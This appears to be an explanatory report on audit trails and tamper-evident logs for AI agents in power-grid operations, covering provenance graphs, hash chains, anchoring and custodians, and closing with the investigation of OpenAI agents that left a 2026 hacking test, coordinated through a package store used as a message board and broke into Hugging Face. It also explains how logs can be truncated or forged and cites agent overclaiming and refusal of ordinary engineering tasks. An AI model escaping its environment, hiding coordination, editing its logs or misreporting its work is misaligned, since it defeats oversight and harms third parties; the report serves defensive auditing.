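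Power-Agent, a competitor in the same tests, shows how a log of tool calls can miss most of an agent's work. It gave a coding agent a set of MCP tools for pandapower, an open-source simulator. On 473 of the 519 tasks (91%), the agent called none of those tools and wrote its own pandapower code instead, so a log kept at the MCP interface would have been empty for those tasks. Huang and colleagues could still check the work because their test environment logged every state that the solver returned. A grid operator should log those states too, or prevent the agent from running simulations outside the approved tools.

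The choice of tool can affect the cost of a design even when the design passes every safety check. In a separate test, Grid Studio's agent designed grid reinforcements for new projects, with and without an optimiser. Both methods cleared the overloads the projects caused. For a 500-megawatt project on a 118-node grid, the agent's own design cost $173.3 million on average, while the optimiser's cost $71.1 million. An applicant who has to pay for the reinforcements would want a record of whether the optimiser ran.

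### The W3C model and PROV-AGENT

To follow a figure back to its source, an auditor needs the links between the steps as well as a list of them. The W3C's provenance model, from which ENTSO-E took some of its header fields, provides a general way to describe such links. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, explain its three classes:

- An **entity** is a piece of data, such as a grid file or a result.
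- An **activity** is a process, such as a simulation.
- An **agent** is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, which can be a person, an organisation or software.

Standard relations connect them. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. An activity *was associated with* an agent, and an entity *was attributed to* an agent. An activity that depended on another activity *was informed by* it. These relations form a graph that software can search in either direction.

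The standard model has no specific place for a prompt or a call to a language model, so PROV-AGENT adds both. It treats an AI agent as a type of agent, each tool execution and model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. A further entry describes the language model, including its name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on the language model's answer, the graph links the tool execution to that model call.

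Souza and colleagues demonstrated this with a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control options, an analysis program scores them, and a language model picks one for the next layer. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the print. If the decision on layer 2 looks strange, a user can retrieve the exact prompt and response, trace the inputs back to the sensor readings, and find the later layers that the decision influenced.

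The demonstration was preliminary, and the live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development. The first version of the software recorded only a name and an identifier for each AI agent, although the PROV-AGENT model allows for version details. An auditor would need those details because developers can change an agent's tools or instructions without changing its name.

### Tracing a wrong overload figure

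In a hypothetical study of the lines from the earlier switching example, a planner asks whether line A can be out of service for maintenance next Thursday. The agent reports that line B would reach 108% of its limit if line C failed during the work, so the planner postpones it. The figure is wrong because the agent loaded an old grid file that gave line B's limit as 1,000 amperes. Three weeks earlier, a crew had raised the limit to 1,200 amperes by replacing a component that restricted the line.

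The graph for this study contains seven activities:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated |
|---|---|---|
| Model call for planning | The request, instructions and list of tools | Proposed plan |
| Approval by the planner | Proposed plan | Approved plan |
| Load the network | Grid file, version 7 | Network in the session |
| Disconnect line A | Network in the session | Network without line A |
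| Test outages with the solver | Network without line A, list of outages, solver settings | Full results: 1,080 amperes on line B if line C fails |
| Filter the results | Full results | Short list, with line B at 108% |
| Model call for the summary | Short list and earlier conversation | Report, with line B at 108% |

The planner is the responsible agent for the approval, and the language-model agent is responsible for the other activities.

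An investigator starts with the report and reads up the table. The summary prompt already contained 108%, so the language model copied the figure correctly. The filter had taken it from the solver's results, where line B carried 1,080 amperes against a limit of 1,000. The solver had used the network without line A, which came from version 7 of the grid file.

The investigator needs the header of version 8 as well as the graph to see that version 7 was out of date. The header includes the date and a note that version 8 supersedes version 7. The load entry should also contain the file's fingerprint, in case somebody overwrote version 7 and kept the name.

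The investigator can now repeat the solver calls twice. With version 7, line B again reaches 108%, which supports the record. With version 8 and everything else unchanged, its loading is

$$\frac{1{,}080}{1{,}200} = 0.90.$$

The old file therefore caused the false overload. To find out why the agent loaded it, the investigator reads the list of files the agent received. If the list contained both versions, the agent chose badly, and engineers should change its instructions or add a check on the file's date. If the list contained only version 7, the fault lies in how the grid operator distributes files.

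Searching the graph forwards from version 7 finds every other study that used the file. Some of their results may also be wrong, including any that engineers have already acted on. Al-Refai and colleagues list outdated topology among the conditions that most tests of power-system agents do not fully capture, so an agent that did well on a benchmark may still fail to notice an old file.

### Why replaying the language model is weaker evidence

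The investigator repeated the solver calls but not the model calls. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The software then draws a token at random. The temperature $T$ controls how often it picks a less likely one. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different word early in a plan can lead to a different tool call much later. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, note that repeated runs of the same task can differ in the order of tools, the number of calls and the branches the agent follows. If an agent had a 90% chance of repeating each of ten steps, it would repeat the whole study only about 35% of the time.

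Setting the temperature close to zero removes most of the randomness in a language model's choice of tokens, but it doesn't remove the rounding differences that can also make a switching controller choose a different action. These differences can arise when a provider's servers process a request alone one time and together with other requests the next. If a rounding difference changes one token, all the text after it can change too.

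The provider of a hosted model can change the model behind a name, alter its safety filters or withdraw it, and better settings cannot prevent this. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared their own research assistant with two commercial platforms in July 2026 and described both platforms as changing continuously. One platform showed no version number, and the team did not record the other's version or the exact build of its own product, so even the team could not set up exactly the same comparison again.

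A change in safety filters could stop a replay completely. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 115 of the 519 power-system tasks, though these were ordinary engineering questions. If a model began refusing such questions after a study, an investigator might get no answer to a prompt that had worked before.

A grid operator can avoid some of this by running a model on its own computers. Etingov and Biswas list stable versions and better control of confidential data among the advantages, but they warn that local models need computing equipment and may reason less well on complex tasks. If the operator archives the model's weights, it could run the stored prompt many times, as it would test a controller that makes random choices, to see whether the agent loads version 7 rarely or regularly.

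The solver calls are much easier to repeat. Huang and colleagues ran a reference solver without any language model, and it reproduced all 460 published answers in four of the test families. They counted two solutions as the same if the voltages at every node agreed to within 0.0001 of the normal voltage in magnitude and 0.01 degrees in angle. The record should also include the solver's starting values, because the equations for alternating current can have more than one solution. With the same software, settings and starting values, a solver call should normally give the same result.

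The rest has to be stored word for word:

- the request, the plan and each approval
- every prompt as the model received it, with its instructions, skill files, memory and any documents the agent had retrieved
- every response, including failed tool calls
- the complete inputs of each tool call, and the full and filtered results
- any code the agent wrote
- the model's exact version, provider and settings.

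A summary of a prompt is not enough, because it may omit the sentence that led the agent to the wrong file. Full prompts take little storage. If a study makes 50 model calls of 40,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, the prompts take about 8 megabytes. Much of that is repeated conversation, which the archive could store once.

### Who should write the record

The easiest way to document a study is to ask the agent to do it, but an agent that makes a mistake may repeat it in its notes. In an earlier test by Brueckner and colleagues, AI judges assessed nine leading models on scientific work and found overclaiming, the most common failure, in 31.4% of assessments. An agent that overstates its results in a report could also write that it used the latest grid file when it had not.

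K-Dense BYOK therefore keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods and decisions, and can correct an entry only by adding a new one. The application separately logs each tool call's time, inputs and model, and the files the call read or changed. The agent has no tool for writing to this log, so an auditor can check the notebook against it. The notebook is still useful as a statement of the agent's reasons, though its value as evidence is a separate question.

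The log also labels each link between a step and a file according to the evidence for it. A link is "observed" if the tool named the file or if a comparison of the folder before and after a command showed the change. It is "inferred" if another step might have caused the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the agent's claim. If the agent said it had used version 8 of a grid file and the link was labeled "declared", an auditor would know not to rely on that statement.

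Brueckner and colleagues are open about the log's limits, and several would matter in a grid study:

| Limit | Possible effect on a grid study |
|---|---|
| The log omits library versions and random seeds | An engineer may be unable to rebuild the solver's software |
| It omits steps that run on remote computers | Large simulations on rented machines would be missing |
| It stores only a preview of tool inputs above 4 kilobytes | A list of 500 outages at 12 bytes each would be cut short |
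| It does not fingerprint files above 512 megabytes | An edit to a very large result file could go unnoticed |
| It does not show what happened inside a command | A script could read an old grid file without leaving a direct trace |

The last limit applies to the false overload. Reading a file does not change it, so comparing the folder before and after would not reveal that a script had loaded version 7. The auditor would have to find the script and read its code.

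Missing software details are a common reason people can't repeat computational work. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, which combine code and results. Samuel and Mietchen could install the software listed for every notebook, but only 1,203 notebooks ran without an error, and 879 of those gave the original result.

The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it could still edit the log by running a command, unless something else prevents it. The log is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent's commands run with the researcher's permissions. A grid operator should send the log to a separate computer, under an account that the agent cannot use. Cryptographic protection could then reveal later changes.

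PROV-AGENT takes its records from inside the agent's software. Developers add a marker to each tool and wrap each model call in code that saves the prompt and response. This captures the links between model calls and tool calls, which an outside observer might have to guess, but calls to a tool without the marker would be missing from the graph. For grid studies, the MCP server is a good place to keep a second record because the operator can run it independently of the agent's supplier. As Power-Agent's results showed, the operator also has to log any solver that the agent can reach without MCP.

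If nobody captured the links at the time, an investigator can try to reconstruct them. AgentTrails, the prototype by Wu and colleagues, builds a provenance graph from an ordinary log. Let $K(e_j)$ be the names and identifiers in the output $e_j$ of step $j$. The software links that output to a later step $a_i$ if the inputs of the later call mention one of them:

$$e_j \rightarrow a_i \quad \text{if} \quad K(e_j) \cap \text{refs}(a_i) \neq \emptyset, \quad j < i.$$

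The software also looks for weaker evidence, such as the same value appearing in an earlier result and a later input. A language model then suggests changes to the graph. The software keeps exact matches, possible matches and the language model's changes separate. An auditor should also keep them separate, since 1,080 amperes could appear in two unrelated results by coincidence.

Reconstruction can't recover information missing from the log. If versions 7 and 8 of the grid file had the same name, AgentTrails could find an exact match and still not show which version the agent loaded. Its accuracy is also uncertain because the full evaluation is still under way. So far, Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs, and they call the early results promising. The method seems most useful for comparing many runs of the same study. If nine runs loaded the current grid file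 and one loaded an old one, the combined graph would make the odd run easy to find.

### What a utility would still need

Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that agents for power systems still lack the complete audit trail that critical infrastructure requires. They found useful parts in several research systems. For example, PowerChain stores each analysis as a series of steps, and GridMind keeps information about the state of the analysis and the solver. But most developers did not make accountability a design goal, and they rarely specified who is responsible for a result, how the system records a human override, or how its records fit a utility's own procedures.

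Even a complete list of tool calls would therefore be too little. Al-Refai and colleagues want the record to show who requested an action, what data the agent used, which limits it checked and who approved the result. The record should also allow an investigator to reconstruct the system after an incident. Grid Studio's named approvals and RTE's exported scripts each partly meet these requirements. Neither team specifies how long a grid operator should keep the records or who should hold them.

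It matters who holds a record, because one kept inside a supplier's product may not reach the customer. In Brueckner and colleagues' comparison, none of the 20 sets of files from Anthropic's Claude Science contained a record of the software environment. According to Anthropic's documentation, the application keeps one internally, but the team did not test whether a user could retrieve it. A utility that ran the drill for testing vendor independence before buying the product would find such a gap.

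A named approval also needs a record of what the approver was shown. If the planner had signed the study with the 108% figure, the signature would identify the planner but not show whether the screen had displayed the grid file's version and date.

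## Logs that reveal tampering

A record of an approval is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since. After a line trips, the control-room staff, the grid operator, the agent's supplier or an intruder could each have a reason to alter the log, and an ordinary text file shows no sign of an edit. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect a later change but can't prevent it. The cryptography behind such logs is decades old, and two proposals from 2026 apply it to AI agents' records.

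### Two proposed record formats

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents built on language models. It is an internet draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but the IETF's page listed the first version as an individual submission, and the second version's file name still follows the format for one. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also an individual draft, offers another design. A grid operator therefore can't yet buy equipment that follows an agreed format.

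The draft's compliance claims also need checking. According to the references in Zhao (2026), *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 are both about logging, and neither was final in September 2026. The draft describes the first as a standard on life-cycle processes and the second as one on transparency.

Every record in the draft has twelve mandatory fields. For the agent's proposal to open the coupler, they might contain the following:

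| Mandatory field | Entry for the 14:05 proposal |
|---|---|
| Record identifier | A random code |
| Time | 14:05:02, with the time zone |
| Agent identifier | The switching agent |
| Agent version | 2.1.0 |
| Session identifier | A code shared by all records from this run |
| Action type | Escalation, one of seven types |
| Action details | Reason: a person must approve. Sent to: control room |
| Outcome | Escalated |
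| Trust level | L2, on a scale from L0 to L4 for how well others have verified the agent's identity |
| Previous record's identifier | A random code |
| Previous record's hash | 64 characters |
| Phase | Written before the action |

The draft recommends that the opening record of each session include a hash of the agent's configuration. The operator could use the hash of its manifest there, since a version number such as 2.1.0 would not identify the weights, action list and grid model. The draft also has 15 optional fields, including one for a person who overrides the agent, but none specifically for a person who approves its actions.

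*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts more into each record, with eight fields covering the action the model proposed, the policy checks, the human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent consulted, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The approval field includes the prompt the approver saw, so an auditor could check whether the screen had displayed a grid file's date.

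Neither format stores the full observation. The draft forbids raw inputs in the log and allows only their hashes, and the Flight Recorder's field for sources also uses hashes. A grid operator would have to store the observation separately. The operator could then use the hash to confirm that the stored observation matches the one recorded, but not to recover a lost observation.

### Hashes, canonical form and signatures

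A hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash, which earlier sections used as a fingerprint to identify files. Both proposals use SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash as the first.

A hash depends on the exact bytes, so two records with the same meaning can have different hashes. One program might write line A's loading as 0.96 and another as 0.960, or they might put the time and the agent's name in different orders. Software therefore puts each record into a canonical form before hashing it, with a fixed order for the fields and one way to write each number. Sharif uses a published set of rules for JSON, a common text format. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a compact binary format because they consider JSON's numbers and character encodings too easy to write inconsistently.

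Anyone can calculate a hash, so it doesn't identify who wrote the record. A digital signature identifies the writer, who signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signatures are optional in Sharif's draft.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses a keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation. This is simpler than a signature, but writing and checking the log require the same secret, so an outside auditor who could verify the log could also forge it.

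### A chain for one switching action

Signing each record separately would still let someone remove a record or change the order. A hash chain prevents this from going unnoticed by linking each record to the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is record $i$ in canonical form and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. The switching action from the first section could produce this chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

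| Record | Contents | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05: the agent proposes opening the coupler | 3f9a |
| 2 | 14:08: an engineer approves; the screen shows a warning about line B | c41e |
| 3 | 14:10: the coupler is open; line A carries 850 A | 08d2 |

Suppose that line B later trips and someone edits record 2 to say that the screen showed no warning. An auditor recalculates the chain from the start. Record 1 still gives 3f9a. Record 2 now gives 77b0, but the stored hash is c41e, so the check fails there. If the forger has also replaced c41e with 77b0, the check fails one step later, because 77b0 and record 3 together give e65f instead of 08d2. (Sharif's format stores the hash of each record inside the next one, so even the simple edit would show up at record 3.)

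A forger who also replaces 08d2 with e65f has rebuilt the whole chain, so every check passes. Signatures would stop an intruder who lacks the private key but not someone who controls it, such as a dishonest employee who runs the log.

Deleting the last record is even easier. Records 1 and 2 still give 3f9a and c41e, and neither refers to record 3. The remaining log looks the same as it did at 14:09, after the engineer had approved the action but before the result arrived.

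Sharif addresses this with a closing record that states how many records the session contains. But the forger can delete this record too, which makes the session look like one in which the agent crashed. The draft calls for monitoring software to add a substitute closing record after a crash, so the log could end up recording a deliberate deletion as a crash.

### Outside anchors and Merkle trees

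The solution is anchoring, which means giving the latest hash to someone outside the operator's control. If an outsider has held 08d2 since 14:10, the operator can't later present a log that ends in c41e or e65f without contradicting the outsider's copy. The outsider doesn't need to see the records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes anchoring as giving an "existence and integrity proof", which shows that the record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since.

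The time of the anchor determines how much it can prove. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time. If the service stamps the engineer's approval at 14:08:05, the approval must have existed before the command at 14:08:12. With an anchor at midnight, somebody could have written the approval at 21:00, after line B had tripped. Sharif estimates that a request to such a service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the control software could wait for the stamp before sending an ordinary switching command.

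A plain chain is inconvenient for checking one record among many. To link the 14:08 approval to an anchor a million records later, an auditor would need data about every record in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Write $m_i$ for the hash of record $i$. For four records,

$$m_{12} = H(m_1, m_2), \qquad m_{34} = H(m_3, m_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(m_{12}, m_{34}).$$

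The operator can prove that record 3 is in the tree without revealing records 1, 2 or 4. It gives the auditor record 3, $m_4$ and $m_{12}$. The auditor hashes the record to get $m_3$, combines that with $m_4$ to get $m_{34}$, combines $m_{34}$ with $m_{12}$, and compares the result with the anchored root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million records need about 20, since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, and at 32 bytes each the proof takes

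$$20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}.$$

At the Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, the million records themselves would take 512 megabytes.

The Flight Recorder uses both structures. It chains the individual events and puts every 100 of them into a Merkle tree with root $M_t$, where $t$ is the number of the batch. It then links each batch to the previous one,

$$R_t = H(M_t, R_{t-1}),$$

and sends only $R_t$ to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain so that no single company can rewrite it. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next batch's link no longer matches.

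An intruder can still change anything written since the last anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume one event per second, so a batch of 100 events is anchored every 100 seconds. A switching controller that writes one record every five minutes would take more than eight hours to fill the same batch. A grid operator should therefore anchor at fixed times and immediately after a disturbance, rather than after a set number of events.

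### Tests of detection, speed and storage

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They made each kind of change at ten positions, including the last two records. They ran the check with different parts of the system switched on and found no false alarms.

| Change | Detected by the chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
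| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different version of events | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figure means that the chain exposed the change at nine of the ten positions. It missed the change at the last record, which someone hiding a recent mistake would be most likely to target, so the figure is not the chance of catching a real forger. The tests also assumed that the forger wouldn't recalculate the later hashes. If the forger had, the chain alone would never have exposed the change. The Merkle tree can expose a change to the last record only if the forger can't rebuild the tree, so it too depends on a copy kept elsewhere.

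*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* has a similar weakness in its test. Its keyed chain exposed all 500 changes to logs of ten entries when the attacker did not know the key. But its deletion test removed an entry from the middle of the log, where a chain detects deletions easily.

The Flight Recorder is fast enough for most grid uses. On one laptop-class computer, the median time to record an event rose from 20 microseconds for plain JSON to 48 for the full system, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, although the paper's abstract mistakenly gives the totals as the increases. Closing a batch and signing its anchor took around 30 milliseconds, which is harmless for a controller that acts every five minutes, but an inverter that has to respond within milliseconds would need to do this in the background.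 A replay of 38 real events from coding agents showed a similar pattern, but 38 events are too few to establish much.

Losing records in ordinary operation may be a greater danger than forgery. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system in which one program proposes an action, another checks it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the log. When the programs handled one action at a time, the log was complete. Jing then had several processes write to the log at once:

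| Simultaneous writers | Records lost before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The fix made each process lock the file, write its record in one piece and wait until the disk had stored it. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Jing ran everything on a single Windows computer, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. The problem still matters for grids because a disturbance makes many devices report at once, and a log with this fault would lose the most records then, when an investigator most needed them.

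A hash chain might not reveal the loss. If a record disappears before the next one is linked, the software links the next one to the last surviving record, and the chain looks intact. Some of Jing's records also reached the disk damaged, and the program that read the log skipped them without a warning. A grid operator should number each event at its source and regularly check the log for gaps and unreadable lines.

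Large logs also slow down the programs that search them. With 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds and finding a recent one took 164. Reading the file backwards cut the time for recent records to under a millisecond, but finding the oldest still took 228 milliseconds. A controller that wrote three records every five minutes would reach 50,000 lines in about 58 days, so its log needs an index if a safety check has to search it.

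### False, missing and forged records

A valid chain protects a false record, such as the frozen meter's reading for line B, just as well as a true one. The same applies to logs of what language-model agents wrote. *Hearsay* (2026) points out that an entry in such a log shows that the agent produced certain words, not that they are true.

A chain also cannot show that the log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two months with identical logs, in one of which the agent also took a forbidden action and did not log it. The hashes, signatures and anchors of the entries are the same in both months, so nobody can tell the months apart by checking the log. In Zhao's teaching example, a company's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail server recorded four.

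According to Zhao, *Hearsay* describes an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into records written by an agent's own software. A hash chain over those records detected none of them, but comparing the records with a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. If an entry appears only in the outside log, the agent's software omitted it. If an entry appears only in the agent's log, the software invented or rewrote it.

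A grid operator's SCADA archive already holds a record of commands separate from the agent's log. The operator could compare the two every night and investigate any switching command that appeared in only one. The comparison wouldn't cover options the agent considered and rejected, because those never reach SCADA. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending every action through protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would let an outsider confirm that nobody had switched off the recorder, but the researchers haven't built the system yet.

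Finally, someone may steal the signing key and sign new records that look genuine, and the theft may go unnoticed for months. Anchors limit the damage, because a thief who takes the key on Tuesday can't change a log that the operator anchored on Monday. Everything signed with that key after Monday's anchor is doubtful. Hood (2026) proposes that the platform running the log sign the entries, so that the agent never holds the key. Sharif recommends, but does not require, a separate recorder with its own key for agents at trust level L2 or above. This separation protects the log from the agent but not from an administrator who controls both the agent and the recorder.

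### A public ledger or an independent custodian

A public ledger is most useful when the parties to a dispute trust no common institution. A grid operator might blame a foreign supplier's agent for an outage, while the supplier suspects the operator of editing the log. If the state owns the grid, the supplier may not trust the national regulator either. Each side can check the disputed records against a public anchor without having agreed on a trusted third party in advance, even if one of the companies has since closed.

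Anchoring a log to a blockchain can be cheap, depending on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work of 100 anchors on a test network and applied assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At those rates, an anchor every five minutes would cost about $1,980 a day on Ethereum and 66 cents on the other network. Actual fees can change quickly.

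But the ledger holds only a hash, so if the operator loses the records, the anchor proves that a log once existed but can't be used to recover it. An operator could also delay its anchors, and nobody would notice unless they were watching for them.

An independent custodian, such as a regulator, a national laboratory or an auditing firm, can hold the records themselves. It can notice within a day that a daily log is missing, compare logs with SCADA data, and give investigators access without waiting for the operator. A panel like the one that investigated the Iberian blackout could request an agent's records from one place. The custodian can also restrict who reads the records and correct a procedural mistake, which a blockchain can't do.

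Everyone has to trust the independent party that holds the protected copy of the log, but an intruder could break into that party's computers, or a government could pressure it. The party also has to be truly independent. Sharif suggests that a compliance team could hold the copy, but a team inside the same company answers to the same managers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes more generally that an append-only log run by the operator still requires trust in the operator.

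Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on one. They didn't test their system against either. For a power grid, a custodian seems the better main choice, because regulators already exist and missing records are at least as likely a problem as forged ones. The custodian could then publish one hash a day on a public ledger. This would prevent it from secretly rewriting its archive and, at the cheaper network's assumed price, would cost less than a dollar a year.

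### When the log itself becomes a target

A more complete log is also more useful to an attacker who steals it. A switching controller's log contains line loadings, network layouts and the results of safety checks. Those results rank outages by how badly each would overload the grid, so the attacker could see which lines to target for the most damage. The log would also provide some of the network knowledge needed to construct false measurements. If the agent is a language model, its logged prompts could also contain staff names and confidential plans.

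Encryption is the most direct protection. In the Flight Recorder, a master key generates a key for each batch, and the batch key generates a separate key for each event. An operator can therefore give an investigator the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the other 997. The hashes still match, so the investigator can confirm that the three are genuine.

This works while the operator cooperates. A court that demands a batch key can read every event in the batch, and a thief who gets the master key can read the whole archive. Some information also stays unencrypted, including the time and the name of the tool, so anyone who sees the log can tell without a key that the agent used "open coupler" at 14:08.

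Hashes can also leak information when the original text has few possible values. The controller in the second section chooses from 508 actions. If the hashed text contains only the action, a thief can hash all 508 descriptions and find the match in a fraction of a second. Sharif's draft says that nobody can recover the original content from its hash, which is reasonable for long, unpredictable text but not for these descriptions. Adding a random value to each description before hashing prevents this attack, as long as the operator stores the random values separately from the hashes.

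Limiting access means separating the data by use. Sharif wants raw inputs and outputs kept in a separate system from the log, with its own access rules. Zhao recommends that an outside recorder keep only the fields needed for the check it supports. For example, to confirm that every switching command had an approval, the recorder needs the command, the approval and their times, but not the load on every line.

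The operator could also log less, which reduces what a thief can steal, but it has to decide what to omit before knowing which failure it will need to explain. Replacing staff names with role codes hinders an investigator little if a protected list links the codes to people, but omitting observations would be much more serious. Bindschaedler and colleagues omit the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

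Deleting a record later, for instance after a privacy request, breaks the chain. Sharif's draft replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so the check can continue past it. Anyone with write access could use the same method to remove an inconvenient approval and give privacy as the reason. The tombstone shows that a record is missing, but the chain does not protect the stated reason, so an auditor should treat the tombstone as a gap and ask the custodian for proof of the request. With the Flight Recorder's encryption, the operator could instead destroy the event's key and leave the chain untouched. The operator would also have to destroy or replace the batch key, since anyone who has it can generate the event's key again.

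Much of the sensitive data already exists in SCADA archives and grid models, so not keeping an agent's log would remove only part of the risk. Of the data the log adds, the safety-check results are the most dangerous, so they deserve the strictest protection, with separate keys and a copy on a computer not connected to the control network.

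## Investigations of OpenAI's agents in 2026

Even when nobody has altered a log, investigators have to piece its entries together to work out what happened. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations that followed show in unusual detail how people reconstruct what AI agents did in another organization's systems.

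These investigations did not involve a power grid, but a grid operator whose agent had gone beyond its permitted tasks would need many of the same records. The grid investigations described earlier dealt with inverters, relays and generators, and the accounts of agents in control rooms include no comparable incident.

### How two companies matched their records

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, a security tool flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an internal store of software packages as a message board during a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the store unavailable. OpenAI took the store offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response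 did not yet grasp the importance of the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from their company's logs. On 20 July, while investigating another alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

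The two credentials alone left some doubt about whether both companies were investigating the same event, because several intruders can hold the same stolen credential. The server name and the storage account made it much more likely that they were. A grid operator should therefore record details that also appear in other organisations' logs, such as account names, network addresses and command sequence numbers.

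### What METR was allowed to see

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| What METR received | What it did not receive or had agreed not to assess |
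|---|---|
| 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning | The chance to run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation |
| About $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for analysis | The full extent of the security breach |

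OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, the period that nearly all the transcripts cover. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to an empty package store. OpenAI told METR that the switch erased the earlier messages, but wrote in its own report that it preserved the old store's data. If the messages survive there, they could still be examined.

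OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, calls the terms extremely restrictive and asks for the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The objection is reasonable, because a company that chooses the dates and can edit the report has considerable influence over what the public learns, even if every record is genuine.

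The first visits showed that a selection of records can easily mislead investigators. OpenAI's staff had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, but most of those transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated this check on about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced only 25% of them to the transcripts METR had. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering every run of the test in the relevant week that mentioned the main message board. METR might not have noticed the gap without the board, which gave it a separate record to check the transcripts against.

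METR repeated its check on 100 messages from the larger collection. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote each one and six to a likely agent but not an action, and it could not trace one. METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone does not quite support this, because 99 successes out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 94.6%.

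The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Counting messages, agents and participants

METR's three main figures are about 1,200 agents, over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 participants in the attack. These figures come from different methods and are not equally reliable.

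The store held about 20 million files and folders. The agents had begun their messages with "zz", which left 1.2 million entries to examine. Most were fragments of files, because an agent had to split a long file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. METR's software sorted the entries by their wording and reassembled the files. For 7 to 13 July, it counted:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
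| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "stop" | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files, reassembled from 972,978 entries | 5,161 |
| Total | 75,449 |

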